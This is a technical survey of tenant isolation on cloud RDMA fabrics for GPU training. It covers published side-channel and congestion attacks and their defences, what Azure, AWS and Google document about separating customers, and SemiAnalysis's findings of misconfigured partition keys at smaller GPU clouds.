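MTRDMA needs no new hardware. Wang and colleagues load a small library into each container's programs. It intercepts requests to create a queue pair or register memory, and refuses any that would exceed the tenant's quota. They tested it on 100 Gbit/s ConnectX-6 adapters:

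| Attack | Victim alone | No defence | With MTRDMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour with 100 queue pairs | 91.5 Gbit/s | 5.0 Gbit/s (94.5% loss) | 91.45 Gbit/s (0.08% loss) |
| Neighbour with 16,384 small memory regions | 90.4 Gbit/s | 21.4 Gbit/s (76.3% loss) | 90.29 Gbit/s (0.1% loss) |

Two earlier systems, PeRF and Justitia, control how fast tenants send. Under the first attack, the victim still had losses of 88.4% with PeRF and 87.3% with Justitia, because both systems act only after the neighbour has created its queue pairs.

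Linux can cap the number of RDMA objects a container creates, but the cap counts queue pairs and memory regions together. A cap of 20 kept the first attack from thrashing the cache, but it also limited a key-value store that needed 1,000 memory regions to 13.

MTRDMA's quotas work only if they are small. Wang and colleagues assume that the total number of queue pairs across all tenants stays below the point where the cache starts to fail, which is 50 to 100 per port on a ConnectX-6. With 20 tenants, that leaves at most five each. This may suit a small service, but a training job whose GPUs communicate with many others would need more. The team also ran MTRDMA with 256 tenants, but measured the speed and fairness of creating queue pairs, not whether the cache still worked well.

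A tenant with root in its container can bypass the library, so MTRDMA keeps the Linux cap as a backstop and compares its own records with the kernel's about once a second. In one test, a tenant that bypassed the library requested 100 queue pairs and got nine.

*Noisy Neighbor* proposes another defence, HT-Verbs, which exists only as a design. It would run on the DPU and throttle containers whose behaviour looks abnormal.

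| Defence | What it assumes about the tenant | What the provider has to control |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual functions with traffic classes | It competes only for bandwidth | The host |
| Justitia | It willingly uses a modified library | The host |
| Harmonic | It can't change the RDMA driver that talks to the adapter | The host's kernel or hypervisor, and the PCIe switch |
| MTRDMA | It has root only inside a container | The host's kernel and the container platform |
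| HT-Verbs | It follows the RDMA protocol | The DPU |

Harmonic and MTRDMA fail if B rents the server as bare metal, because B then controls the kernel. Neither covers virtual machines that reach the adapter only through SR-IOV. Lou and colleagues consider adapter isolation unnecessary on bare metal, but A and B would still share the switches.

### Pause frames and congestion control

RDMA slows down badly when packets are lost, so fabrics are designed not to drop any. Ethernet fabrics do this with priority flow control (PFC). When packets from one link fill a switch's buffer past a threshold, the switch sends a pause frame back along that link, and the device at the other end stops sending. That device's own buffer may then fill, causing it to pause its neighbours too.

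Congestion control is meant to make pauses rare. In DCQCN, the default scheme on Nvidia's adapters, a switch marks packets when its queue grows long. When marked packets arrive, the receiver notifies the sender, which cuts its rate sharply and then raises it slowly.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoRDMA*, a different team from the one behind MTRDMA, showed that short bursts of traffic can make pause frames mislead congestion control. Suppose A and B have each rented a fifth server in a second group, where A5 and B5 connect to the same leaf switches. B1, B2 and B3 all send to B5 at once:

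1. Packets for B5 arrive up to three times as fast as its link can carry them, and the leaf switch's buffer fills.
2. The leaf pauses the spine switch that is sending those packets. The pause also holds up A1's packets to A5, which use the same link and the same priority.
3. A1's packets queue in the spine switch, which marks them as congested.
4. A5 reports the marks, and A1 cuts its rate.
5. B's burst ends after perhaps a millisecond, but A1 takes much longer to get back to full speed.

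Partition keys, separate routing tables and packet filters would let all of B's packets through, because the packets travel only between B's own machines.

The attack should be much weaker when A and B each have four servers in one group. The leaf would then pause B1, B2 and B3 directly, and A's servers are on other ports. The tenants might still compete for the switch's buffer memory, which many switches share among their ports. Keeping each tenant inside one group is therefore useful protection, but a group of 32 servers has only 256 GPUs, and many training jobs need more.

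The LoRDMA team tested the attack, with permission, on a cluster belonging to the Chinese video company Kuaishou. It had eight servers, each with a 100 Gbit/s ConnectX-6 adapter, and six switches. The attacking machines sent bursts of 10 milliseconds every 110 milliseconds, so each one used on average only

$$100 \times \frac{10}{110} \approx 9\ \text{Gbit/s}$$

The victims ran the standard benchmarks for NCCL, the library that sums A's gradients. The loss ranged from 18.23% for all-to-all, in which every GPU sends different data to every other GPU, to 56.12% for all-gather, in which every GPU collects all the other GPUs' data.

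These figures are harder to interpret because the paper lists one server as both a victim and an attacker. This may be a misprint, but if it isn't, part of the loss could have come from sharing that server's adapter. The switch records do support the team's explanation, since they show that one switch sent many pause frames while another received many congestion notices.

The team also simulated a larger network, with at most one attacking machine under each leaf switch. A single half-millisecond burst from four or eight attacking machines delayed groups of related transfers by a median of 8.11% to 52.7%, depending on the workload and the amount of other traffic.

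Such an attack is hard to spot. Monitoring that averages traffic over 50 milliseconds can miss a one-millisecond burst, and the burst looks ordinary because RDMA connections normally start at full speed. An operator who looks for the cause where A's packets are waiting may find none of B's packets there. LoRDMA suggests tracing pause frames back to the switch that sent the first one.

Prevention is even harder. Overlay networks may hide the physical layout from B, but tenants still share the links. Giving each tenant its own queue in every switch would help, but commercial switches have only a few queues per port. Spreading packets over many paths, as Alibaba's Stellar does, can reduce the load on links between switches, but not on the last link to a server, because packets usually have no other path to it.

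Overloaded adapters can cause pauses as well. *Noisy Neighbor* counted up to 44,440 pause frames when one container flooded its adapter with requests. On a larger fabric, the switch connected to that adapter would have to hold its incoming packets, and the congestion could spread to other tenants. The study used only two servers, so it doesn't show how far the congestion could spread.

InfiniBand uses credits instead of pause frames. Each device reports to its neighbour how much buffer space it has free, and the neighbour sends no more than that. The effect on A could be similar. If the leaf switch next to B5 has no free space, the spine switch gets no credits, and A1's packets to A5 have to wait.

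InfiniBand can also divide a link into virtual lanes with separate credits. A provider could put tenants A and B in different lanes, but the standard allows only 15 lanes for data, so this wouldn't work for many tenants. The LoRDMA tests covered only Ethernet, and their percentages don't apply to InfiniBand, which has its own congestion control.

### What timing reveals

LoRDMA also used round-trip time to measure congestion. It rose in proportion to queue length, so the attackers could judge the effect of their bursts without access to any switch.

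If tenant B timed its own packets on a link it shares with tenant A, it might learn when A is training and how long each step takes, because training jobs send gradients at regular intervals. The team didn't test this, and traffic from other tenants would make the pattern harder to detect.

*Pythia* (Tsai, Payer and Zhang, 2019) describes an attack that gets more specific information from an adapter. In the setting described in its code repository (WukLab's *Pythia*), the attacker and the victim use different machines but read data from the same server over RDMA. The server's adapter keeps recently used records, such as address translations, in its on-board memory. When that memory is full, the adapter moves some records to the server's main memory, and requests that need them take longer. By timing its own requests, the attacker can work out which data the victim has been using.

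The attack took 57 microseconds and was 97% accurate. It was run in a laboratory and on CloudLab, a public cloud for computer science researchers.

Pythia reveals which data the victim accesses, but not its contents. This could be serious if the server held a medical database and B could tell which patient's record A had opened. It matters less for gradients, because they pass around a ring in the same order every time.

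*Bankrupt Covert Channel* (Ustiugov, Petrov and colleagues, 2020) points out that Pythia needs the server to divide its RDMA memory into small pages, but servers built for low latency often use large ones. Another possible defence is to watch for the attack from a DPU, as *Efficient RNIC Cache Side-channel Attack Detection through DPU-driven Architecture* (Liao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes.

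### A covert channel through a third server

Bankrupt, the channel that Ustiugov and colleagues built, exploits large pages. It also needs a program in the victim's environment.

Suppose tenant A installs a software package that contains spyware. The spyware finds a secret on A1, but A's network controls keep it from sending anything out. A cooperating program runs on B1. The two programs can't exchange packets, but each can use RDMA to reach its own private memory on the same storage server.

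The server's memory is divided into many independent banks. Each bank can deliver only about 10 Gbit/s, much less than a fast adapter can request. The spyware sends a 1 by overloading a single bank with reads of its own memory, and a 0 by doing nothing. The accomplice receives the bits by repeatedly reading its own memory in the same bank and checking whether the replies are slow.

Ustiugov and colleagues measured the channel on a private cluster of six machines and on CloudLab. Their rates count only the bits that arrived correctly. But the receiver doesn't know which bits are wrong, so it needs error correction, which uses up part of the capacity. If errors are independent and equally likely for 0s and 1s, a channel with reported rate R and accuracy a can reliably carry at most

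$$C = \frac{R}{a}\,\bigl(1 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2(1-a)\bigr)$$

The last column applies this formula to the published figures:

| Setting | Accuracy | Reported rate | Highest reliable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private cluster, no other traffic | 82.4% | 114 kbit/s | 45 kbit/s |
| Private cluster, link about 70% full | 73.5% | 67 kbit/s | 15 kbit/s |
| Private cluster, link about 70% full, larger bursts | 95.4% | 65 kbit/s | 50 kbit/s |
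| CloudLab | 82.2% | 74 kbit/s | 29 kbit/s |
| CloudLab, larger bursts | 96.8% | 51 kbit/s | 42 kbit/s |

The settings with the highest reported rates on CloudLab and on the busy private cluster are therefore not the best ones for a spy. The channel is a serious threat to keys and passwords, but a poor way to steal a large model. At 42 kbit/s, leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about 6 milliseconds, while leaking a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, would take about ten months.

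The provider would have trouble noticing the spyware's traffic. At the setting with the highest reported rate, the spyware added only 0.31 GB/s of memory traffic on the storage server, and processors don't count traffic for each memory bank separately. Ustiugov and colleagues propose using a cipher to assign addresses to banks, so that a tenant can't predict which addresses share a bank, but this would require new processors. Their tests used Intel processors from 2016, so the rates on current servers could be quite different.

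Intel confirmed that the channel works, but said it gives no security guarantees when untrusted parties can use RDMA-equipped servers. Ustiugov and colleagues report that Microsoft said Azure's design protects it from the attack, but they don't describe that design.

### What whole-server rental removes

Tenants who share a server, in containers or in virtual machines with virtual functions, are exposed to all of these problems. Renting whole servers removes some of them:

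| Attack | What A and B have to share | When both rent whole servers |
|---|---|---|
| Exhausting caches, processing units or PCIe bandwidth (Husky, *Noisy Neighbor*, MTRDMA's tests) | An adapter | Gone from A's own servers |
| Pythia | A server that both read over RDMA | Remains if the provider offers such a server |
| Bankrupt | Memory on a third server, plus a spy inside A's environment | Remains if the provider offers such a server |
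| LoRDMA | Switches and links | Remains |
| Timing a shared queue | Switches and links | Remains in principle, but the LoRDMA team didn't test what B could learn |

A shared storage server brings back part of the problem that whole-server rental solves, because requests from A and B pass through the same adapter. In one of Kong and colleagues' tests, an attacker sharing a machine with a key-value server stalled the server, which also stopped its clients, including those on machines the attacker wasn't on. B couldn't carry out some of the attacks because it wouldn't have its own virtual machine on the provider's storage server, but its requests would still compete with A's for the adapter's caches and processing units.

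Moving shared storage to the front-end network removes this contention from the back-end fabric. It also removes the shared server that Pythia and Bankrupt rely on, unless tenants access the storage over RDMA on that network too. Tenants still share the back-end switches, so to protect tenant A from bursts like LoRDMA's, the provider has to keep each tenant within its own group of servers or give tenants separate links.

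## What the large clouds disclose about their training clusters

Tenants who rent whole servers still share switches, and only the provider can see how it has configured them, so customers have to rely on what the provider publishes. Oracle has explained its InfiniBand design at some length, but Microsoft, Amazon and Google mostly cover isolation in their user manuals, as part of the instructions for setting up a cluster. A customer can usually learn from these manuals where the boundary between tenants lies, but much less about how the provider enforces it.

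### Scale sets and partition keys on Azure

Microsoft Azure rents out its large training machines as virtual machines connected by InfiniBand. Each H100 virtual machine has eight GPUs, as does each of tenant A's servers. On a similar virtual machine with AMD's MI300X GPUs, Microsoft gives each GPU its own 400 Gbit/s InfiniBand connection. Nearly all of Azure's InfiniBand machines use SR-IOV, so the tenant has root in the guest and a virtual function, while Microsoft keeps the physical function.

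Customers create these machines in groups called scale sets. Microsoft says that machines in different scale sets are isolated from each other, even within the same cluster. To communicate over RDMA, machines must be in the same scale set or the same availability set, another kind of group.

Microsoft's *Set up Message Passing Interface for HPC* explains that each group has its own partition key. The key stays the same for as long as the group exists, even if the customer adds or removes machines. Ubuntu's *Public cloud high-speed interconnects* also lists one key per availability set and says that the cloud runs the subnet management.

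In Microsoft's guide, "tenant" means the group, not the customer. If A put A1 and A2 in one scale set and A3 and A4 in another, the two pairs would have different keys and couldn't exchange gradients over InfiniBand. A customer can therefore also use scale sets to isolate its own jobs from each other.

A guest can read its own key table, and some programs require the user to look up the right key. Microsoft tells users to read positions 0 and 1 and use the larger value, such as 0x800b. The top bit of that key is 1, which means the guest is a full member of the partition, and the remaining bits give the partition number, 11.

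Judging by the same instructions, Azure probably runs its default partition in limited mode, which is the safe setting. A full member of the default partition would have the key 0xFFFF, the largest 16-bit value, so "use the larger" would always pick the wrong key. The rule works if the second key is 0x7FFF, the limited-member key. A tenant can check this by reading the two entries.

Neither the table nor Microsoft's two guides show whether the switches also check keys. If B took over B1's adapter through flaws like the two Nvidia disclosed in July 2026, only those checks could stop a forged key. The guides also don't mention management keys or a static topology file. Azure depends on these less than Oracle does with its bare-metal tenants, because a virtual function normally can't send subnet management packets, but they would matter again if the firmware failed.

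Customers' ordinary network rules also may not apply to InfiniBand. On Azure, those rules belong to a virtual network, which InfiniBand machines don't need to communicate over RDMA. The RDMA network has its own address range, 172.16.0.0/16, and Microsoft warns customers not to use an overlapping range in their virtual networks.

### Jobs larger than a scale set

An InfiniBand scale set can hold up to 100 virtual machines by default, or 800 GPUs at eight per machine. Microsoft can raise the limit to 300 machines, or 2,400 GPUs, on request.

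Azure has run much larger jobs. *Performance at Scale* (Affaticati, Rastegari and colleagues, 2025) reports a benchmark on 1,344 virtual machines with 10,752 H100 GPUs. It ran only 2.3% slower than on Eos, Nvidia's bare-metal supercomputer. At 300 machines per scale set, the job would have needed five scale sets, which would have been isolated from each other according to Microsoft's guide.

Microsoft must therefore have made an exception. It may have allowed one very large scale set, given several scale sets the same partition key or used some other kind of group. Affaticati and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, don't explain which.

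If Microsoft only raised the limit, the scale set is still the boundary. If it can join scale sets, it has a process for putting two groups into one partition, and a mistake in that process could put two customers in the same partition. A smaller customer on the same cluster would want to know who can join scale sets and whether anything checks the result, as Nvidia's NICo software does every 60 seconds.

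### Guest RDMA on Azure's Ethernet network

On 18 November 2026, Microsoft opened a second kind of RDMA to customers. *Announcing Public Preview of Guest RDMA for Azure Boost* describes RDMA between ordinary virtual machines over the front-end network. Azure Boost moves network and storage work from the host's processor to dedicated hardware, including a network card called MANA.

Microsoft designed MANA itself. In *RDMA on MANA*, Sharma (2023) explains that Microsoft built it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the owner can change after manufacture. That may let Microsoft fix some flaws without waiting for a vendor's firmware. Because the card is Microsoft's own, outside researchers can't buy one and test it, as Kong and colleagues did with Nvidia's adapters. According to Lockwood, who keeps notes on supercomputing hardware, guest RDMA on this card uses RoCE.

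Guest RDMA isn't a replacement for the InfiniBand fabric. A single connection can reach 100 Gbit/s, a quarter of what each H100 or MI300X gets on the back end, and none of the virtual machine sizes in the preview have GPUs. Microsoft still expects it to be useful for AI, for instance to save checkpoints (copies of a partly trained model) or to move a language model's cached working data between GPU hosts and machines with more memory.

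This could bring back the interference that whole-server rental removes, because general-purpose virtual machines usually share a server, and so a network card, with other customers' machines. Nobody seems to have published tests of this interference on MANA.

Microsoft's announcement gives customers little information for judging isolation. In it, Microsoft doesn't explain how it separates customers' RDMA traffic, whether a customer's network rules apply to that traffic or whether the packets are encrypted. The announcement covers speed, supported machines and setup, and includes a quote from Silk, a storage company whose latency fell by up to 78%.

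### Amazon's Elastic Fabric Adapter

Training machines on AWS, Amazon's cloud, send their back-end traffic through a device called the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA) instead of using InfiniBand or RoCE. AWS's *Elastic Fabric Adapter for AI/ML and HPC workloads on Amazon EC2* explains that programs send commands directly to the device, bypassing the operating system as they would with InfiniBand. The device then sends the data over Amazon's own transport protocol, Scalable Reliable Datagram (SRD), which handles congestion control. EFA is part of Nitro, the hardware that runs AWS's network controls outside the tenant's host.

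The boundary between customers is the virtual private cloud (VPC), a private network that a customer creates in its account. EFA traffic isn't routable and can't leave its VPC or its availability zone (one or more nearby data centres). So if A and B have separate VPCs, B1 can't send an EFA packet to A2, whatever B does inside its virtual machine.

AWS lists no exception to this rule, even for shared storage, which other providers handle with limited membership or route leaking. Shared services on AWS have to use the ordinary network, which is still available on the same machine and has the usual routing between VPCs.

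Within a VPC, security groups control which machines can communicate. Each group is a set of machines with rules about the traffic they may send and receive. AWS's *Create and attach an Elastic Fabric Adapter to an Amazon EC2 instance* requires every EFA to be in a group that allows all traffic to and from its own members. Without those rules, AWS blocks EFA traffic between the machines, according to AWS's *Get started with EFA and NIXL for inference workloads on Amazon EC2*.

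EFA traffic bypasses the guest's kernel, so a firewall there couldn't block it. AWS must therefore enforce the rules outside the guest, presumably in the Nitro hardware, where root access on B1 wouldn't help B remove them.

The rules are also coarse, since machines in a group must be able to send each other any traffic. If A wanted to separate two jobs, it could put A1 and A2 in one security group and A3 and A4 in another. It shouldn't rely on subnets, the smaller networks that make up a VPC. In July, AWS announced that EFA traffic in its Chinese regions could now cross subnets if the security groups allowed it (AWS, 2024). A customer who had separated two jobs only by subnet, with the same security group for both, may have lost that separation.

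AWS lists EFA support for P-series GPU machines and for machines with Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, but none of these has a bare-metal version. B would therefore have root in a guest, as on Azure. AWS also offers EFA on many bare-metal machines without GPUs, so some customers with root on a whole host may use the same network. AWS describes EFA as built to work on its existing network infrastructure, which suggests that customers share switches and that the VPC boundary is logical, not physical.

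### Encryption on Amazon's fabric

AWS's *Data protection*, a guide for customers who run high-performance clusters, says that EFA traffic between cluster members is "automatically encrypted" with no loss of performance. The Nitro hardware encrypts the traffic using authenticated encryption with a 256-bit key, so the receiver can detect packets altered or forged by someone without the key. Oracle's account of its clusters and the guides from Microsoft and Google contain no comparable statement about RDMA traffic.

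The statement is broader than the evidence AWS gives for it, because the same guide says that only "some instance types" encrypt traffic this way. AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2* lists them. As of May 2026, the list included the P5 and P6 GPU machines and those with Trainium2 chips. It didn't include the P7 machines, which have Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, or those with Trainium3, although AWS offers EFA on both. AWS may simply not have updated the list yet. A customer can check the current position with a command that shows every machine type that supports encryption in transit:

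```
aws ec2 describe-instance-types \
  --filters Name=network-info.encryption-in-transit-supported,Values=true
```

Customers can also require encryption. An AWS setting for VPCs allows new resources only on compatible Nitro machines and drops unencrypted traffic. Its monitoring mode lets customers look for unencrypted traffic before they turn on enforcement.

How much the encryption adds to isolation depends on who shares a key. If each VPC had its own keys, the Nitro hardware at B1 couldn't decrypt one of A's packets sent there by mistake, and a forged packet from B would fail the authentication check at A2. But if the Nitro hardware used the same key for every customer, encryption would protect A from someone who tapped a cable but do little to protect it from B. Neither of AWS's two data protection guides explains how AWS assigns the keys.

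### Google's closed RDMA networks

Google's customers also create a separate network for RDMA inside their account. Google Cloud's *RDMA network profiles* describes three types:

| | RoCE for virtual machines | RoCE for bare metal | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | A3 Ultra, A4, A4X | A4X Max | H4D |
| GPUs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Addresses | IPv4, chosen by the customer | IPv6, assigned by Google | IPv4, chosen by the customer |
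| Customer's own firewall rules | A limited set | None | None |

Falcon is Google's own transport protocol for RDMA. Google offers it only on H4D, a machine type for scientific computing, so customers who rent GPUs for training get RoCE and can't assume that Falcon's features protect their gradients.

None of the three types of network can have external addresses, VPN connections, address translation to the internet, customer-defined routes or peering with another VPC network. Only a machine's RDMA adapters can join, and its other network cards have to use a normal network. Google also blocks IP forwarding, which would let a machine send packets under an address other than its own. If a customer tries to turn on an unsupported feature, Google returns an error, according to Google Cloud's *Create and manage firewall rules for RoCE VPC networks*.

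Tenant A therefore can't accidentally open its RDMA network to B, for instance through a badly chosen route. But these restrictions only limit what customers can configure, and they don't show how Google's switches keep two closed networks apart. Google doesn't explain in these guides whether it uses VLANs, VXLAN or something of its own. According to its description of firewall logs, Google Cloud records permitted traffic once each time a tunnel is established, which is a small clue that RoCE packets cross the fabric inside some kind of overlay.

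The firewall for RoCE virtual machines separates a customer's own workloads from one another. It allows all traffic by default, and customers can write rules only for incoming traffic. A rule can allow or deny traffic from every source, or allow it from machines with a particular secure tag, a label that the customer controls through its Google account. Rules can't filter by port or protocol, and they can't distinguish remote reads from remote writes, as JANUS can.

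Suppose A uses A1 and A2 for one job and A3 and A4 for another. To separate them, A would:

1. Give A1 and A2 the tag "job 1" and A3 and A4 the tag "job 2".
2. Add a low-priority rule that denies all incoming traffic to all four machines.
3. Add a higher-priority rule that lets machines tagged "job 1" receive traffic from machines with the same tag.
4. Do the same for "job 2".

An intruder on A3 could then no longer reach A1. The second step is easy to forget, but without it the other rules have no effect, because the firewall already allows all the traffic they permit. The firewall doesn't track connections, so when A1 writes to A2, a rule must also allow A2's acknowledgement to reach A1. Using the same tag for source and destination allows traffic in both directions.

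Customers get limited evidence of whether their rules work. Google logs only a sample of the packets a rule denies, at most once every five seconds, and doesn't log traffic allowed by default. Its tool for testing whether one machine can reach another doesn't support RDMA networks, so A would have to run its own tests between machines.

On bare-metal A4X Max machines, customers can't set firewall rules. They get a single subnet that Google creates, so they would presumably need two networks to separate two jobs. Isolation between customers is also hardest on these machines, because B would have root on the server itself. Google doesn't explain in its RDMA guides whether B also controls the adapter, or whether locks like Nvidia's Secure Host prevent that.

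Google also reserves 28 UDP ports and a small range of IPv6 addresses on the bare-metal RDMA networks, but doesn't give a reason. If Google's software uses them to communicate with the machines, B could try to interfere with that traffic, and A would want to know what protects it.

### Whether the largest customers have neighbours

A customer large enough to fill a whole cluster may not need most of these controls if its fabric is dedicated, meaning that no other customer's machines connect to any of the switches. If it has a large partition of a shared fabric instead, a single configuration error may expose it to other customers, even when it has most of the machines.

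A provider can also give a customer its own leaf switches while customers share the spines. In Nvidia's reference design, 32 servers share a set of leaf switches, so a job on 1,344 servers, like the one in Azure's benchmark, could fill exactly 42 groups. (Microsoft may use a different layout.) B would then have no machine on A's leaf switches. That should greatly weaken attacks like LoRDMA, which relied on A and B both receiving data through the same leaf. But a packet could still pass from B to A through the spines if the partitions were wrong.

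The best-documented case is a cluster that Microsoft announced in October 2025, with more than 4,600 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs joined by InfiniBand. Nvidia's Ian Buck, in *Microsoft Azure Unveils World’s First NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Supercomputing Cluster for OpenAI*, describes it as "purpose-built for OpenAI's most demanding AI inference workloads", and insideHPC's *Azure Unveils NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Supercomputing Cluster for OpenAI* (2025) gives the same purpose. So OpenAI was to use it mainly to run models rather than train them.

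Based on the numbers, OpenAI seems to have received whole racks. A rack has 72 GPUs, so 64 racks would have 4,608. Allocating whole racks helps with isolation because the GPUs in a GB300 rack also share an NVLink network, which would have to be separated too if two customers split a rack. Microsoft divides each rack into 18 virtual machines, so 64 racks would contain 1,152, almost four times the documented limit for a scale set.

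It is less clear whether the cluster has its own fabric. "Purpose-built" indicates who the cluster is for, but a provider could use the word whether or not the fabric was separate. Microsoft announced the cluster together with a new series of virtual machines and called it the first of many, in a plan to reach hundreds of thousands of these GPUs. Microsoft also says its network design lets customers train models on tens of thousands of GPUs, several times the number in this cluster. It could therefore have built the fabric as a separate network or as the first part of a larger one that other customers would later join.

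Three details would settle the matter:

- whether any other machine connects to the same switches, including machines that the provider uses for its own work;
- whether the cluster has its own subnet manager, or its own control system on Ethernet;
- what happens to servers the customer isn't using, since a provider might want to rent them to someone else.

The same details matter at Oracle's site for OpenAI, at Microsoft's Fairwater data centres and in Rainier, the cluster that Amazon built for Anthropic, because a data centre with one main customer can still connect its switches to other machines. Rainier uses Trainium2 chips. If Anthropic rents them as ordinary Trainium2 machines, the VPC boundary and encryption apply there too, and would give the traffic some protection even if the fabric were shared.

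A dedicated fabric would keep B's packets away from A without relying on partition keys, and B couldn't slow A down or measure the timing of A's traffic at a shared switch. It wouldn't protect A from an intruder already on one of A's machines, who could reach far more in a partition covering 10,000 GPUs than in one covering 32. A large customer may therefore still want to divide the fabric by job. Servers can also still pass from one customer to another if the provider moves them in from another cluster or rents them out again later.

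### Disclosures on the seven properties

The table below compares what the providers have published about the seven properties that would make A safe from B. "Stated" means the provider claims the property directly, "implied" means it follows from something else the provider has published, and "not disclosed" means the accounts discussed so far don't cover it. The table measures openness, so a provider with many gaps may still have strong isolation.

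Several entries are judgement calls. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are marked "implied" for false identities and changes to the fabric because their tenants work inside virtual machines, while the provider sets the addresses and network rules from outside. The Google column doesn't cover its bare-metal machines, where this reasoning fails.

Hiding A's machines is harder on InfiniBand than on Ethernet. If an Ethernet fabric delivers none of B's packets to A, B can't probe A's machines. On InfiniBand, B might still learn about them by querying the subnet administrator. Oracle says it allows only a limited set of these queries, to prevent information leaks. Microsoft doesn't mention any limit in its guides.

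Azure's InfiniBand network has enough capacity for every machine to send at full rate, and Amazon's congestion control runs in a device that tenants don't control. Both should limit how much B can slow A, but neither company guarantees a speed that B can't reduce. Alibaba has addressed one cause of such slowdowns, its shared forwarding rules.

To clear leftover data, AWS destroys the encryption keys for a machine's local solid-state drives and resets every block when the customer stops or terminates the machine. Its guide doesn't cover GPU memory or the network adapter. Oracle gets a partial entry for leftover data, based on its signed firmware.

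| Property | Azure (InfiniBand) | Amazon (EFA) | Google (RoCE, virtual machines) | Oracle (InfiniBand) | Oracle (RoCE) | Alibaba (Stellar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No packets between tenants | Stated | Stated | Implied | Stated | Stated | Implied |
| No false identity | Implied | Implied | Implied | Stated | Implied | Implied |
| No changes to the fabric | Implied | Implied | Implied | Stated | Implied | Not disclosed |
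| No view of A's machines | Not disclosed | Implied | Implied | Stated | Implied | Not disclosed |
| No slowing A down | Implied | Implied | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Stated for forwarding rules only |
| No inference about A's activity | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Nothing left for the next tenant | Not disclosed | Stated for local drives only | Not disclosed | Implied for adapter firmware only | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

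## What smaller GPU clouds document and what tests of them found

Most neoclouds publish less about their fabrics than Oracle does, but outsiders have rented or borrowed clusters from some of them and tested tenant isolation from inside them. The research firm SemiAnalysis has published the most detailed results. At several providers, its testers could list far more machines than they had been given.

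### Documentation from five providers

CoreWeave, Nebius, Crusoe, Lambda and Together AI describe their isolation in very different ways:

| Provider | What customers share | How the provider describes the separation |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | A multi-tenant cloud | A routing table and VXLAN network for each tenant or namespace |
| Nebius | Physical InfiniBand fabrics | A unique partition key for each GPU cluster |
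| Crusoe | InfiniBand networks | Partitions that customers create |
| Lambda, 1-Click Clusters | The network, but no servers | "Logical network segmentation" |
| Lambda, Private Cloud and Superclusters | No servers or cluster network | Dedicated equipment |
| Together AI | Fabric and storage | Virtual machines, with "zero visibility into adjacent tenants" |

Of the smaller GPU clouds, Nebius documents its isolation most clearly. Its *InfiniBand™ networking for Compute virtual machines with GPUs* explains that clusters in the same physical fabric can't communicate over InfiniBand because they have different keys. Customers can choose among 12 named fabrics. All the virtual machines in a cluster must belong to the same project, which makes it harder to add another customer's machine by mistake.

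Crusoe leaves more of the setup to its customers. According to Crusoe's *Managing InfiniBand networking*, a customer creates a partition and then starts virtual machines in it, with a limit of five partitions per InfiniBand network. Tenant A could use two partitions to separate two training jobs. The recommended NCCL settings include one for virtual functions, which suggests that guests don't control the whole adapter. If so, they normally can't send subnet management packets. Neither Crusoe nor Nebius mentions management keys, switch enforcement or limited membership in these guides.

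CoreWeave describes a more elaborate design, but it's unclear how much of it applies to the back-end fabric. In July 2026, CoreWeave wrote that its bare-metal servers have BlueField-3 DPUs, which enforce firewall rules and wrap and unwrap VXLAN packets. By September, it attributed DPU protection only to "supported" servers. CoreWeave's separate guide to its InfiniBand and RoCE back-end fabrics covers speed but doesn't explain how either fabric separates customers.

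For RoCE, CoreWeave mentions a VRF as part of the configuration that connects a server's RDMA ports to a customer's containers. If the VRF is configured on the server, a tenant with root there could bypass it, so the leaf switches would still have to separate customers.

Lambda's isolation depends on the product. Lambda's *Security posture* promises 1-Click customers their own servers and network cards, along with "logical network segmentation", which could mean partition keys or something else. For Private Cloud, Lambda dedicates the network as well as the hardware. Lambda's *Superclusters Security Overview* (2025) goes further and rules out shared components behind the perimeter firewall. Customers of either dedicated product don't need partition keys to keep others out. In its review for the November 2025 ratings, SemiAnalysis wrote that Lambda was still working on InfiniBand security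 keys for multi-tenant isolation.

Together AI promises that tenants on a shared fabric can't see each other, without explaining how it prevents this. It runs customers' workloads in virtual machines, and SemiAnalysis described the isolation as strong and layered, much like Nebius's.

A provider that names an isolation mechanism may not have configured it correctly. Sessionize's *From Bare Metal to Multi-Region AI Cloud*, the abstract of a talk about the roughly 3,000-GPU platform of FPT, a Vietnamese cloud, lists partition-key isolation among the topics. But Nanos, Nishball and Patel report in *FPT CLOUD* that when SemiAnalysis tested FPT in November 2025, its testers could see every other endpoint on the network. FPT had misconfigured both the partition keys and the SA_Key, which controls trusted queries to the subnet administrator.

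### How SemiAnalysis tests a cloud

SemiAnalysis has rated GPU clouds in its ClusterMAX reports since March 2025. For the November 2025 edition, *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*, Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) tested clusters of two or four servers that were supposed to be isolated. Each server had eight adapters, so they should have seen 16 or 32 endpoints. They saw far more at "many different providers", which they blamed on missing or misconfigured partition keys. They didn't give the number of providers.

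An April 2026 update named two of the providers with faults, FPT and Ori. Ori, which had since become part of Radiant, had "the exact same issues", according to Nanos, Nishball and Patel in *Radiant/Ori*.

The next round ran from April to July 2026 and covered 32 clusters from 25 providers. Nanos and colleagues divide their testing into three phases: an audit that takes minutes, performance tests that take hours, and reliability tests that take days. They also interviewed providers and customers about design decisions that a tenant can't see. In this round, they expanded their security testing from checking software versions to full audits, using publicly known vulnerabilities and help from AI models. They needed only a standard package of diagnostic tools to find the InfiniBand faults, and one provider had already installed it for them.

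The team reported its findings to every provider and gave each one 90 days to fix the problems before publication. When a provider was slow, silent or hostile, the team raised the matter with that provider's current and prospective customers and investors. The team says that no deadline expired and that it either verified each fix or received written confirmation.

The August 2026 report doesn't name the providers in its InfiniBand cases, so outsiders can't check the findings with them. It also omits how many of the 25 providers used InfiniBand and how many had a fault on the fabric. The tests therefore show that some commercial clouds make these mistakes, but not how common the mistakes are.

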